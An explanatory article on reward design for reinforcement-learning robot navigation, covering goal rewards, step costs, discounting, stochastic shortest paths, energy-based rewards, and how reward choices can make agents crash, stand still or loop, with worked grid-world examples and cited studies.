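# Goal rewards and step costs in robot navigation: how they work and where they fail

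## The navigation problem and its reward function

Robot navigation is the problem of getting a mobile robot to a chosen place without collisions and in reasonable time. Engineers can write the driving rules by hand, have the robot plan a route on a map, or use reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error. After every step, a rule called the reward function gives the robot a number, and a learning program adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the total. The designer no longer has to work out how the robot should drive, but does have to decide what to reward.

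The usual reward function for navigation has two parts. The goal reward, R, is a large positive amount that the robot receives once, when it reaches the destination. The step cost, c, is a small fixed amount that is subtracted from the reward at every step. Papers also call it a time penalty, a slack penalty or a living reward. According to *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation* (2022), which deals with robots that search for a given kind of object, most reward functions in learned visual navigation have these two parts.

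### A robot in a grid

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has an example small enough to solve completely, and Hahsler solves it in *MDP*, a set of course notes with code. The floor has three rows of four cells, one of which is filled by a wall. The robot starts in the bottom left corner. The goal is in the top right corner, with a trap directly beneath it.

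Each cell is a state, in which the robot can choose one of four actions: up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.1. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it was. The reward is +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the trap and −0.04 for every other move. An episode is one run, from the start until the robot enters the goal or the trap or runs out of time. The return is the sum of all rewards in the episode. If the robot never slips, it can reach the goal in five moves, four with a reward of −0.04 and the last with a reward of +1, for a return of 0.84.

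If moves never slipped, the robot would need only a list of five actions. Niekum, in the lecture slides *Markov Decision Processes*, calls such a list a plan and contrasts it with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The difference matters once a move slips. Hahsler wrote one policy by hand that always goes up and turns right on reaching the top row. Without slips, it follows the same five-move route from the starting corner as the best policy. But if the first move slips to the right, the robot ends up directly below the wall, and the hand-written policy drives it into the wall repeatedly until another slip frees it. From that cell, the hand-written policy earns about 0.36 on average, against 0.70 for the best one. From the start the gap is smaller, 0.699 against 0.737 over 1,000 simulated episodes each, because the slip is rare. Hahsler also tested a policy drawn at random,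 and every one of its 1,000 episodes hit the limit of 100 moves, with a return of −4.

The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards for a robot that follows the policy. The table shows the best action in each cell and the cell's value under the best policy.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | right, 0.852 | right, 0.908 | right, 0.958 | goal |
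| Middle row | up, 0.802 | wall | up, 0.700 | trap |
| Bottom row | up, 0.745 (start) | left, 0.695 | left, 0.651 | left, 0.428 |

Each cell's value depends on the values of the cells the robot can reach from it. In the cell to the left of the goal, the best action is to go right. With probability 0.8, the robot reaches the goal and receives 1. With probability 0.1, it slips upward into the outer wall, loses 0.04 and stays in the same cell, where it can still expect 0.958. With probability 0.1, it slips down, loses 0.04 and lands in a cell with a value of 0.700. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.918 + 0.1 × 0.660, which equals the cell's own value of 0.958. This relation between a state's value and the values of the states that can follow it is the Bellman equation, which can also be used to find the values. Hahsler's program starts with zero in every cell and repeats the calculation across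 the grid until the numbers stop changing, which takes 58 rounds. The best policy is then to take, in each cell, the action with the highest average outcome.

Some of those choices are close. In the third cell of the bottom row, going left and taking the long way round is worth 0.651, while going up past the trap is worth 0.633. A different step cost could reverse that choice.

### The general form

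The grid is an example of a Markov decision process, a model that came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, whatever happened earlier. A reward with the same property, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, is a Markov reward. The basic navigation reward is about as simple as a Markov reward can be:

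reward for a step = R, if the step ends at the goal

reward for a step = −c, otherwise

One more number completes the specification. The grid's return was a plain sum, but many designers count later rewards for less. They choose a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once more for every step of delay. With r₁, r₂, r₃ as the successive rewards, Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define the return as

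G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1 this is the plain sum again. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives two reasons for using a discount factor. It keeps the return finite when an episode could go on forever, and it gives more weight to rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the robot needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting gives the robot some incentive to be quick even without a step cost. Discounting also limits how far ahead the robot plans. Murphy's rule of thumb is that γ = 1 − 1/T suits a horizon of about T steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, which would be too short for a robot that has to cross a building.

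Hahsler's program could calculate the best policy because it was given the probability of every slip. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real robot in a corridor. Reinforcement learning works without them by having the robot act, usually in a simulator at first, and using the rewards it collects to shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher returns. A real robot also rarely has access to its exact state, so it must rely on a camera image or laser scan and its memory of earlier ones. Researchers call this problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The goal reward and step cost can stay the same in this setting.

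### Rewards as costs

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* equates reward in reinforcement learning with cost multiplied by −1 in motion planning and control theory. A control engineer who minimises total cost and a reinforcement learning researcher who maximises return can therefore be solving the same problem.

Treated as a cost, the navigation reward goes back to the shortest-path problem, which is to find the route with the smallest total length through a network of points and links. If every link has the same length c, the total is c times the number of moves, so c is the step cost. Niekum similarly presents Markov decision processes as search problems whose moves have uncertain results. In Sutton and Barto's example of a robot learning to escape from a maze, the reward is −1 for every step before escape, and there is no goal reward. Knox points out for a grid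 of the same kind that the return is the negative of the time to the goal, so anyone can see what the robot is rewarded for.

The goal reward, R, is newer than the step cost. A shortest-path problem doesn't need it because every route being compared ends at the destination. A learning robot can also crash or wander until the time limit, and R distinguishes arriving from those outcomes.

### The form in current use

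Researchers still use this reward, but usually with other terms added. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment for indoor robots that steer by camera. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −0.1 for a collision. On all other steps, the robot loses 0.01 and receives a progress reward equal to the distance by which it has come closer to the goal. The paper describes this reward, apart from the collision term, as the common one for driving to a given point. The goals lie 4 to 8 metres away, so if the simulator measures distance in metres, the progress rewards on one route add up to several times the goal reward.

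*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot moving through crowds a reward of 10 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 20 for a collision and a penalty of 0.025 at every step. It too adds a progress reward, and it penalises the robot whenever it comes within 0.25 metres of a person.

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses an unusual variant that combines the step cost with a speed reward. The speed reward has the same coefficient as the step cost and grows with the robot's forward speed, so the two cancel exactly at top speed, while the full step cost applies at a standstill. Together, they penalize the robot for moving slowly.

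Definitions of arrival vary. For Shen and colleagues, the robot has arrived when it is within 0.3 metres of the goal. In *X-NavDP* (2026), which covers several robot bodies including a humanoid, the robot must come within 0.5 metres and slow to less than 0.25 metres per second, and a four-second timer must then run out. A robot that passes the goal at full speed would meet the first definition but not the second. *X-NavDP* also uses a step cost of 0.025, but this does not mean that the two systems penalize time equally. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so a step cost is meaningful only relative to the other rewards and the length of a step.

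### Reward, score and true objective

The learning program uses the reward function during training. The reward function is easy to confuse with the measure researchers use to score the finished robot, and with the true objective, which is what the people concerned want from the robot, whether or not anyone has written it down.

Shen and colleagues train on the reward above but evaluate with separate measures. They run 500 test episodes in each setting and report success rate, collision rate, timeout rate, travel time, path length and the largest change of speed. No single measure is enough to judge a robot. In their hardest comparison, among 20 simulated pedestrians who mostly ignored the robot, the worst method had the shortest average path, 17.0 metres. It was an older method that steers by simulated forces of attraction and repulsion, and it collided in 69% of its episodes. The new policy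 averaged 20.5 metres and collided in 6%.

Success weighted by path length (SPL) is a common way to combine two of these measures. *GLST* (Liang, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a four-legged robot whose destination can change on the way. A failed episode scores 0. A successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the robot covered, so a robot that walks 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 scores 0.5. The SPL is the average over all episodes. On chains of five goals, the robot reached a success rate of 79.2% and an SPL of 0.70. Its training reward includes a constant step cost, but SPL does not take time into account. A robot that moved very slowly along the shortest route and still arrived before the time limit would get a perfect score, despite incurring the step cost many more times than a faster robot.

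Scores can also be incomplete. Lee and colleagues point out that two well-known indoor benchmarks, the Habitat Challenge and GOAT-Bench, ignore collisions, so a robot can do well on them while scraping along the furniture. Some researchers have no score separate from the reward. Knox describes a review of reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Of eight papers that added guiding terms to the reward and that the reviewers could examine in full, three reported their results as return. This is a weak test because, if the reward function is wrong, a car can get a high return by learning the wrong task.

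According to Knox, people can rank the possible outcomes of a run, including gambles between outcomes, from better to worse, and a perfectly aligned reward function ranks them in the same order. A reward function is misspecified if its best policy is not what its designer wanted. To avoid this, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

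By that standard, the step cost is an awkward case. If somebody is waiting for the robot, each second of delay matters to them, and c can represent how much. But Liang and colleagues justify their step cost as a way to discourage idling and detours, and *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* also cites idling. These reasons are closer to advice on how the robot should behave. A designer can choose such a number because training goes well with it, without asking what a second of the robot's time is worth to the people around it.

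The same doubt applies to the whole specification. Nearly everyone wants a mobile robot to reach its goal without wasting time, and a goal reward and a step cost are an easy way to specify that. It is less clear when the policy with the highest return is also the one people would have chosen, and what else they care about that R and c leave out.

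## Why a goal reward and a step cost produce fast arrival

Suppose that a robot reaches its goal after T steps. It pays the step cost c at every step and receives the goal reward R at the end, so without discounting its return is

G = R − cT

Some designers, including Russell and Norvig, do not apply the step cost to the step that reaches the goal. The return is then R − c(T − 1), which is equivalent to raising the goal reward by c, so the ranking of routes does not change.

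A 40-step route and a 50-step route both earn the goal reward R, so the shorter one returns 10c more, where c is the cost per step. As long as the robot is certain to arrive, R doesn't affect which route is better. The size of c doesn't either, because any positive c ranks the routes in the same order. If moves can slip, the number of steps T varies from run to run, and the average return is R minus c times the average of T. The best policy is then the one that arrives soonest on average.

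The size of R starts to matter when the robot can choose not to go. Suppose it can end the episode at once with a return of zero. Setting off is then worthwhile only if the total step cost, cT, is less than R, so the trip must take fewer than R/c steps. With R = 1 and c = 0.01, the limit is 100 steps. Reaching a goal 90 steps away gives a return of 0.10, while reaching one 120 steps away gives −0.20. Shen and colleagues' values of 10 and 0.025 give a limit of 400 steps, ignoring the other terms in their reward.

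Most navigation robots have no such exit. Standing still does not avoid the step cost, because the robot still loses c at every step until a time limit or a crash ends the episode.

### Discounting also rewards speed

With a discount factor γ below 1, and discounting from the moment of departure, the return is

G = γᵀR − c(γ + γ² + … + γᵀ)

Sutton and Barto leave the first reward undiscounted, which divides everything here by γ and again changes no comparison.

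If c is zero and γ is below 1, only γᵀR remains, which shrinks with every extra step. If c is zero and γ is 1, the robot receives the same R however long it takes to reach the goal, so it has no incentive to arrive quickly.

When a designer uses both, as many do, the result is less obvious. Let K = cγ/(1 − γ), which is the total discounted cost of paying c for ever. Summing the series gives

G = γᵀ(R + K) − K

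The arrival time T now appears only in γᵀ. The step cost multiplies that term by a positive number and subtracts a constant, so with discounting it doesn't affect which of two routes is better if both are sure to arrive. It still affects whether a trip is worth making. With R = 1, c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the longest worthwhile trip is 69 steps, down from 100 without discounting.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, derive a similar formula for a robot arm that learns to reproduce a goal image. The robot receives one reward on every step at the goal, including the steps after arrival, and another on every step elsewhere. If the reward at the goal is higher, a later arrival gives a lower return. The goal reward need not be positive, so 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere would work. Lin and colleagues conclude that maximising the return is equivalent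 to minimising the time to the goal. This is correct if each policy has a fixed arrival time, but not if the arrival time depends on chance.

### Routes of uncertain length

For example, a robot might have two routes to a goal with R = 1. Route A always takes 10 steps. Route B goes through a door that is open half the time, and takes 2 steps if the door is open and 20 if it is shut.

| | Route A | Route B |
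|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 10 | 11 |
| Average return with c = 0.01 and no discounting | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average return with γ = 0.9 and no step cost | 0.349 | 0.466 |

Under the step cost, A is better. Under discounting, B is better by a wide margin, although it is slower on average.

This happens because a step cost takes away the same amount for every step, while under discounting each step takes away a tenth of what is left. With a step cost, B's lucky run gains 8c over route A and its unlucky run loses 10c. With discounting, early steps reduce the return more than later ones. Arriving after 2 steps instead of 10 raises the return from 0.349 to 0.810, a gain of 0.461, while arriving after 20 lowers it to 0.122, a loss of 0.227. A gamble on arrival time can therefore raise the expected discounted return even when it makes the average arrival later.

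Gao (2021), in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, points out that γ = 0.9 can also represent a 10% chance of never reaching the next state. Suppose that the robot breaks down with that probability on each step. On route A, it survives all 10 steps 34.9% of the time. On route B, it survives the short run 81% of the time and the long one 12%, which averages 46.6%. These are exactly the discounted returns, and route B's is higher because the robot has a good chance of finishing very soon, before it breaks down. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, states that any discounted problem can be turned into an undiscounted one in which the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. The process then lasts 10 steps on average with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99.

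Adding a step cost to the discounted version does not restore the preference for route A. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, the returns are 0.290 for A and 0.418 for B, as the formula with K implies. Moving γ closer to 1 does restore the preference. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 0.904 for A and 0.899 for B, and the preference switches from B to A at a γ of about 0.975.

Whether A or B is better depends on the purpose. Someone who waits for a delivery robot many times a day and cares about the total delay would choose A, while someone who has no use for the package after five steps would choose B. But designers often choose γ because training goes well with it, and they may not notice that they are also choosing an attitude to risk.

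### Why the robot does not wander for ever

Every route considered so far reaches the goal. The argument that a robot will take such a route rather than circle endlessly comes from the theory of the stochastic shortest path problem, a shortest-path problem in which moves have uncertain results. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted a pursuer to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. They treated the positions of pursuer and target together as one state, which turned the chase into a trip to a fixed destination.

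A policy is proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting state, and improper otherwise. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that the robot incurs no further cost after it arrives, that at least one proper policy exists, and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one starting state. Under these assumptions, they prove that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution and that some optimal policy is proper.

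Any step cost c above zero satisfies the condition on improper policies. Under an improper policy, the robot has some positive probability q of never arriving from at least one starting state. Its average total step cost from that state is at least q × c × n after n steps, which grows without limit. A proper policy on a finite map has a finite average arrival time, and so a finite average cost. However small c is, the improper policy's average cost from that state therefore eventually exceeds the proper policy's.

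The random policy that Hahsler tried on the 4×3 grid is improper, and it never finished within 100 moves. It keeps the robot in four cells, the three in the left-hand column and the one to the right of the top cell. In the top row the robot moves right and then back left, and no slip takes it out of the four cells. Without the limit on moves, the total cost would grow without bound.

This guarantee no longer holds if some steps are free. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, note that an improper policy may be optimal when the robot can circle at zero or negative cost. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, handle free steps by raising every cost below a small ε to ε. Every improper policy then has an infinite cost from some state. As ε shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches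 the best proper policy of the original problem. A very small step cost can therefore be useful even to a designer who doesn't care about time.

Guin and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, say that most practitioners use this kind of objective, in which a run ends at a goal or other terminal state. But most of them also discount, and the guarantee is for undiscounted costs. Hansen warns that under discounting even an endless cycle has a finite cost, which can be lower than the cost of arriving. Suppose a robot can either wait at a cost of 1 per step or finish immediately at a cost of 150. Without discounting, it should finish, because waiting forever has infinite cost. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever costs only 100, so the robot should wait.

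The basic navigation reward avoids this problem because it subtracts the same c for every step. The return is −K if the robot never arrives, and −K plus a positive amount if it does. The problem can arise when moving towards the goal has a higher step cost than standing still.

The guarantee is also only that the run will end. Mathematically, the destination is any state where the step costs stop, and in Russell and Norvig's grid that includes the trap as well as the goal.

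### What a shortcut is worth

The goal (+1) is in the top right corner of the grid, the trap (−1) is directly beneath it, and one move in five slips to the side. Gao gives the best policy without discounting for five published values or ranges of the step reward, −c. The last two columns of the table come from solving the equations for each policy by hand, using a step reward of −2 for the last row.

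| Step reward | What the robot does | Average moves from the start | Chance of ending in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | avoids both exits for ever | no end | 0 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | takes the long way round, with no risk | 7.7 | 0 |
| −0.04 | takes the long way round, with a little risk near the trap | 6.7 | 1.4% |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the shortest way to the goal, past the trap if need be | 6.4 | 2.7% |
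| below −1.6284 | makes for the nearest exit, usually the trap | 5.0 | 89% |

With a step reward above zero, the robot earns reward on every move, so the best policy is never to leave. Next to the goal, it moves left, away from the exit. Next to the trap, it pushes left against the inner wall, because it can then slip only up or down, not into the trap. *Making Complex Decisions*, a set of exercises for the textbook, includes an exercise on this case in which students work out what fraction of its time the robot spends in each cell if it follows such a policy forever.

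When the step reward is zero or slightly negative, the robot again does best by reaching an exit, but delay reduces its total reward little or not at all, so it can push against walls to avoid accidents. The clearest case is the bottom right corner, directly under the trap. If the robot pushes down against the outer wall, it can never slip up into the trap, but it leaves the corner only when it slips left, which happens on one move in ten. If it tries to go left instead, it usually leaves at once, but it has a 1 in 9 chance of ending in the trap first.

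The published boundary of −0.0221 follows from this choice. The safe method takes nine more steps on average than the direct one. The direct method has a 1 in 9 chance of ending in the trap, where the robot gets −1. A robot that gets out can expect about 0.79 from there, so falling into the trap loses 1.79. The two methods have equal expected reward when 9c = 1.79/9, where c is the step cost, which gives c = 0.0221. At a step cost of 0.04, the extra steps would lose more reward on average than the risk of the trap, so the robot goes left.

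Even with a step cost of 0.04, the robot in the third cell of the bottom row narrowly prefers going left to taking the shortcut up past the trap. Gao calculates the average for each action from the values of the neighbouring cells, which include the 0.04 for entering them. The notes draw the grid upside down, so the move up appears there as a move down.

left: 0.8 × 0.655 + 0.1 × (0.611 + 0.660) = 0.6511

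up: 0.8 × 0.660 + 0.1 × (0.655 + 0.388) = 0.6323

If the move succeeds, going up is slightly better than going left, because the cell above is worth 0.660 and the cell to the left is worth 0.655. But the risk of slipping makes left the better choice. A robot that goes up may slip to the right, into the corner under the trap, which is worth only 0.388. A robot that goes left can slip only into the cell above or stay where it is. With a step cost of about 0.045, the robot would go up instead.

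At step costs of 0.085 and above, the robot also stops turning back in the second cell of the bottom row. It still leaves the start by going up, because both routes to the goal take five moves and the upper one is safer. But if it slips to the right on its first move, it carries on and passes the trap. Compared with the policy for 0.04, this saves 0.32 moves on average and adds about 1.35 percentage points to the chance of ending in the trap. The trap is worth 2 less than the goal, so the added risk lowers the expected total reward by 0.027. Saving 0.32 moves raises it by 0.32c, where c is the step cost. The two are equal at the published boundary, c = 0.085.

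With a step reward below −1.6284, the number of moves outweighs nearly everything else. The trap is four moves from the start and the goal is five, so the robot heads for the trap. From the cell beside the trap, going up towards the goal is better on average only if the step reward is just below −1.6284, though Gao says it is better throughout this range. At a step reward of −2, going up returns −1.90 on average and stepping into the trap returns −1.57.

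Each of these policies has the highest return under its reward function, so none is a mistake by the robot. The rewards for the goal and the trap stay the same throughout. Only the step cost changes, and it determines how much risk the robot should accept to save a step. If the trap's reward is 2 less than the goal's, a step cost of 0.04 justifies up to a 2% risk of ending in the trap instead of at the goal for each step saved. Doubling the step cost to make the robot faster doubles that risk to 4%. A designer who knows this can offset it with a larger penalty for the trap.

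### What counts as a step

In these calculations, every step takes the same time, so the penalty for a second of delay is c divided by the length of a step in seconds. If an engineer makes the robot decide twice as often and leaves c unchanged, the penalty per second doubles. Discounting also depends on step length. With γ = 0.99 per step, a future reward loses about 10% of its value per second of delay if a step lasts a tenth of a second, and 1% if it lasts a whole second.

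Steps can also differ in length within one run. Krantz, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021), in *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments*, trained a simulated robot to follow written instructions through buildings. At each decision, the robot picks a waypoint between 0.25 and 4 metres away, and a simple controller drives it there in a straight line. The reward had a success bonus of 2.5, a term for progress and a step cost. If the step cost is the same for every decision, a 4-metre leg carries the same penalty as a 0.25-metre one, so the robot covers ground with the least penalty by always picking the furthest waypoint it can reach.

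Krantz and colleagues considered this behaviour unsuitable for a robot that has to observe its surroundings as it moves. A robot told to enter the bedroom may have to pass several similar doorways first, and it needs to look at each one. They therefore changed the penalty to 0.05 for every 0.25 metres of the chosen distance. Sixteen legs of 0.25 metres and one leg of 4 metres now both incur a total penalty of 0.80. Because the penalty depends on the distance chosen, not the distance driven, it also applies to waypoints that the robot cannot reach. The trained robot picked waypoints 2.3 metres away on average in the first quarter of a run and 0.76 metres away in the last quarter, where instructions tend to be more detailed.

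The new penalty removed the bias towards distant waypoints, but it is based on distance rather than time. Other versions of the robot always moved 0.25 metres per decision. The best of these made about 33 decisions per run, compared with 8 for the best version that chose its own distances. Using measurements of how long a real LoCoBot, a small research robot, takes to turn and drive, Krantz and colleagues estimated that the short-step robot would take nearly twice as long per run, an extra 144 seconds. It also averaged 2.6 centimetres per second, compared with 6.9. A distance penalty doesn't discourage this, because stopping and turning add no distance. However, the short-step versions generally succeeded 2 to 3 percentage points more often.

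### Paying for time or for energy

A penalty for time also affects how fast the robot drives. A straight path of d metres takes d/v seconds at a speed of v metres per second. If the penalty is k per second, the total penalty is kd/v, which falls as v rises. If nothing else in the reward depends on speed, the best speed is the highest one the robot can reach.

People usually walk at about 1.3 metres per second, although they can go faster. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated pedestrians to do the same. They report that the usual method is to make the preferred speed the maximum speed. Pedestrians trained with a goal reward, a progress reward and discounting then walk at that speed most of the time, but they can't go faster when they need to.

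Their alternative is to charge for energy. In a model from research on human walking, a person uses e_s + e_w v² joules per second for every kilogram of body weight, where e_s = 2.23 is the cost of being alive and upright and e_w = 1.26 sets the extra cost of speed. Multiplying by the duration of the trip gives

energy for the trip = (e_s + e_w v²) × d/v = d × (e_s/v + e_w v)

The first term falls with speed, because a faster trip is over sooner. The second rises, because each metre takes more effort. The sum is lowest where its derivative is zero:

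−e_s/v² + e_w = 0, so v = √(e_s/e_w) = 1.33 metres per second

At that speed, walking a metre takes about 3.4 joules per kilogram, compared with 5.1 at 0.5 metres per second and 4.0 at 2.5. The best speed does not depend on the distance d.

This result fails under discounting. Walking uses more energy per second than standing still, and its benefit, that the energy cost ends at the goal, comes only later. Hansen warns about this situation. Suppose the goal is 20 metres away and γ is 0.99 per tenth of a second. Walking there at 1.33 metres per second has a discounted energy cost of about 35 joules per kilogram, compared with about 22 for standing still forever. With an energy cost alone, the best policy is therefore to stand still.

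Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the same in training. They took pedestrians that had already learned to walk to their goals and switched them to an energy cost with a discount factor of 0.99. Even with a goal reward, the pedestrians soon learned to stand still for the whole episode unless the reward also included a progress term or a penalty for failing to finish. Without discounting, they kept walking to their goals.

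Undiscounted training tends to be unstable, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for a reward whose best speed does not depend on γ. They added a progress reward of 2√(e_s e_w) for every metre gained towards the goal. For a pedestrian who walks straight at the goal, the reward per second is then

−e_s − e_w v² + 2√(e_s e_w) v = −(√e_s − √e_w v)²

This expression is the negative of a square, so it is never above zero, and it equals zero only at v = √(e_s/e_w). At that speed, the pedestrian loses nothing at any moment, so the weight given to later moments makes no difference.

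The choice between time and energy also changed how the pedestrians responded to danger. In one test, 20 of them had to reach goals on the far side of a moving obstacle that Kwiatkowski and colleagues call a car. Pedestrians trained with a progress reward and a penalty for exceeding their preferred speed learned to rush across in front of it. Those trained on energy with the progress reward waited for it to pass or started moving behind it. The energy measure, which includes a penalty for not finishing, averaged 85 for the pedestrians that waited and 120 for those that rushed.

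## Crashes, time limits and the price of a collision

The step cost stops when the episode ends, whether the robot has reached the goal or hit a wall. If the robot can expect to lose more reward by continuing than by crashing, the reward function favours crashing.

Take a goal reward of 10, a step cost of 0.1 and a reward of −1 for crashing. Early in training, a robot might arrive on 10% of its runs, run out of time on the rest and take 60 steps on average. Its average return is

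0.1 × 10 − 60 × 0.1 = −5

If it drove into the nearest wall instead, it would lose 1 for the crash and 0.1 for each step on the way, which is much better than −5. A skilled robot that arrives on 95% of its runs and takes 20 steps does better still:

0.95 × 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 7.5

The reward function correctly makes driving to the goal the best policy, but that policy is hard to learn. A learning program usually makes small changes to the current policy and keeps the ones that raise the return. An untrained robot's policy needs a much smaller change to crash early than to navigate. With runs of 60 steps, heading for the goal has a higher return than crashing immediately only if the robot arrives more than half the time. Once the robot crashes within a few steps on every run, it never collects the goal reward and so can't learn from that reward.

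### A trap in learning or a flaw in the reward

Under some rewards, the best policy is to crash. This was true in the 4×3 grid, where a very high step cost sent the robot to the nearest exit, usually the trap. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) give a smaller example in *ROSARL*. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state in one step and another leads to the goal in two. Every step has a reward of −1, so the unsafe ending returns −1 and the goal returns −2. More training cannot help, so the designer has to change the rewards. Any penalty above 2 for the unsafe ending is enough.

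One way to tell the two problems apart is to continue training a policy that already reaches the goal. If the robot keeps going to the goal, the reward is probably sound. If it gives up, the reward or the discount factor favours giving up. By this test, discounting caused the trained pedestrians of Kwiatkowski and colleagues to stop walking under an energy cost.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also describe a problem that could arise early in training, even without discounting. A pedestrian that hasn't yet learned how to reach its goal uses energy until the time limit, even if it stands still. Moving uses more energy, so it learns to stand still. Pedestrians trained with the energy cost from the beginning, without a progress reward, did end up standing still. But those runs used discounting, so they don't show how much of the failure came from this problem.

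### The sign of the per-step reward

A positive reward at every step can make a robot prolong its episodes, and a negative one can make it cut them short. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) studies this effect in programs that learn by copying an expert. In this method, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the learner's reward rises with D. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

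As a control, Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so the learner received the same reward at every step, about +0.69 or −0.69, and no information about the expert. The negative version is a step cost with no goal reward.

The experiments used five small grid worlds. Two of these end early only if the robot succeeds. In one, it has to reach a goal in an empty room, and in the other, it has to find a key and unlock a door to get to the goal. The other three worlds can also end early in failure. In the first, the episode ends when the robot opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. In the second, the robot should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In the third, there is lava on the way to the goal. The table gives success rates over 60 test runs.

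| Reward at each step | Empty room | Key | Four doors | Red then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant, negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| From the discriminator, always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| From the discriminator, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| From the discriminator, either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

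With positive rewards the robots almost never finished, because finishing would have stopped the rewards. Jena and colleagues analyse this problem for an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. A robot can copy the expert up to the last step and then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This returns more than finishing if the discount factor γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, alternating is worth about 50 times as much as the reward for the final step.

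With a constant negative reward, the robot solved the empty room every time, because it could stop the penalties only by completing the task. It did worse on tasks where it could end the episode sooner without succeeding. It never succeeded in the red-then-blue task, since going straight to the blue door is faster. In the four-door task it went to the nearest door, which is the red one about a quarter of the time. (The paper's text reports a 25% success rate for this task, but its table reports 38%.) The 25% success rate on the key task probably has a different cause. That task has no wrong ending, but a robot that has never found both the key and the goal cannot learn which actions bring the ending closer.

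The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that resemble the expert's and negative for others. An agent then gains almost nothing by alternating between right and wrong actions, and it misses later rewards if it ends early. This version had the best results, although the difference between 93% and 97% is only about two test runs.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents two tests for this bias. In both, the robot can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Each step is worth +1 in the first test, so the robot should stay, and −1 in the second, so it should leave. The researchers tried three implementations of the kind of imitation learning that Jena and colleagues used. Two matched the expert in the first test but did worse than random in the second. The third succeeded only in the second.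 Anyone who ran only one test could have mistaken a biased program for a good one.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If no reward is negative and the agent can still gain something, it avoids any action that would certainly end its run at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. This is because ending the run is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero for ever, which is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

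Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore reverse the best policy. The theorem does not apply directly to a robot with a goal reward, because that reward is positive. Such a robot gains from crashing only when its expected return is below the value of a crash, like the beginner's −5.

### Time limits

Designers set a time limit so that an episode ends even if the robot never reaches the goal. With a step cost, the limit also determines the penalty for standing still. At a step cost of 0.1 and a limit of 60 steps, a robot that never moves loses 6. If the crash penalty is only 1 and a crash ends the episode, the robot gets a higher total reward by crashing early. To make standing still better than crashing, the crash penalty has to exceed the step cost multiplied by the number of steps in the limit. Shen and colleagues chose a collision penalty of 20 and a step cost of 0.025, which meet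 this condition for any limit below 800 steps. Lee and colleagues' values of 0.1 and 0.01 would meet it only for limits below 10 steps, if a collision ended the episode.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when the robot reaches a particular state, such as the goal, and is truncated when time runs out.

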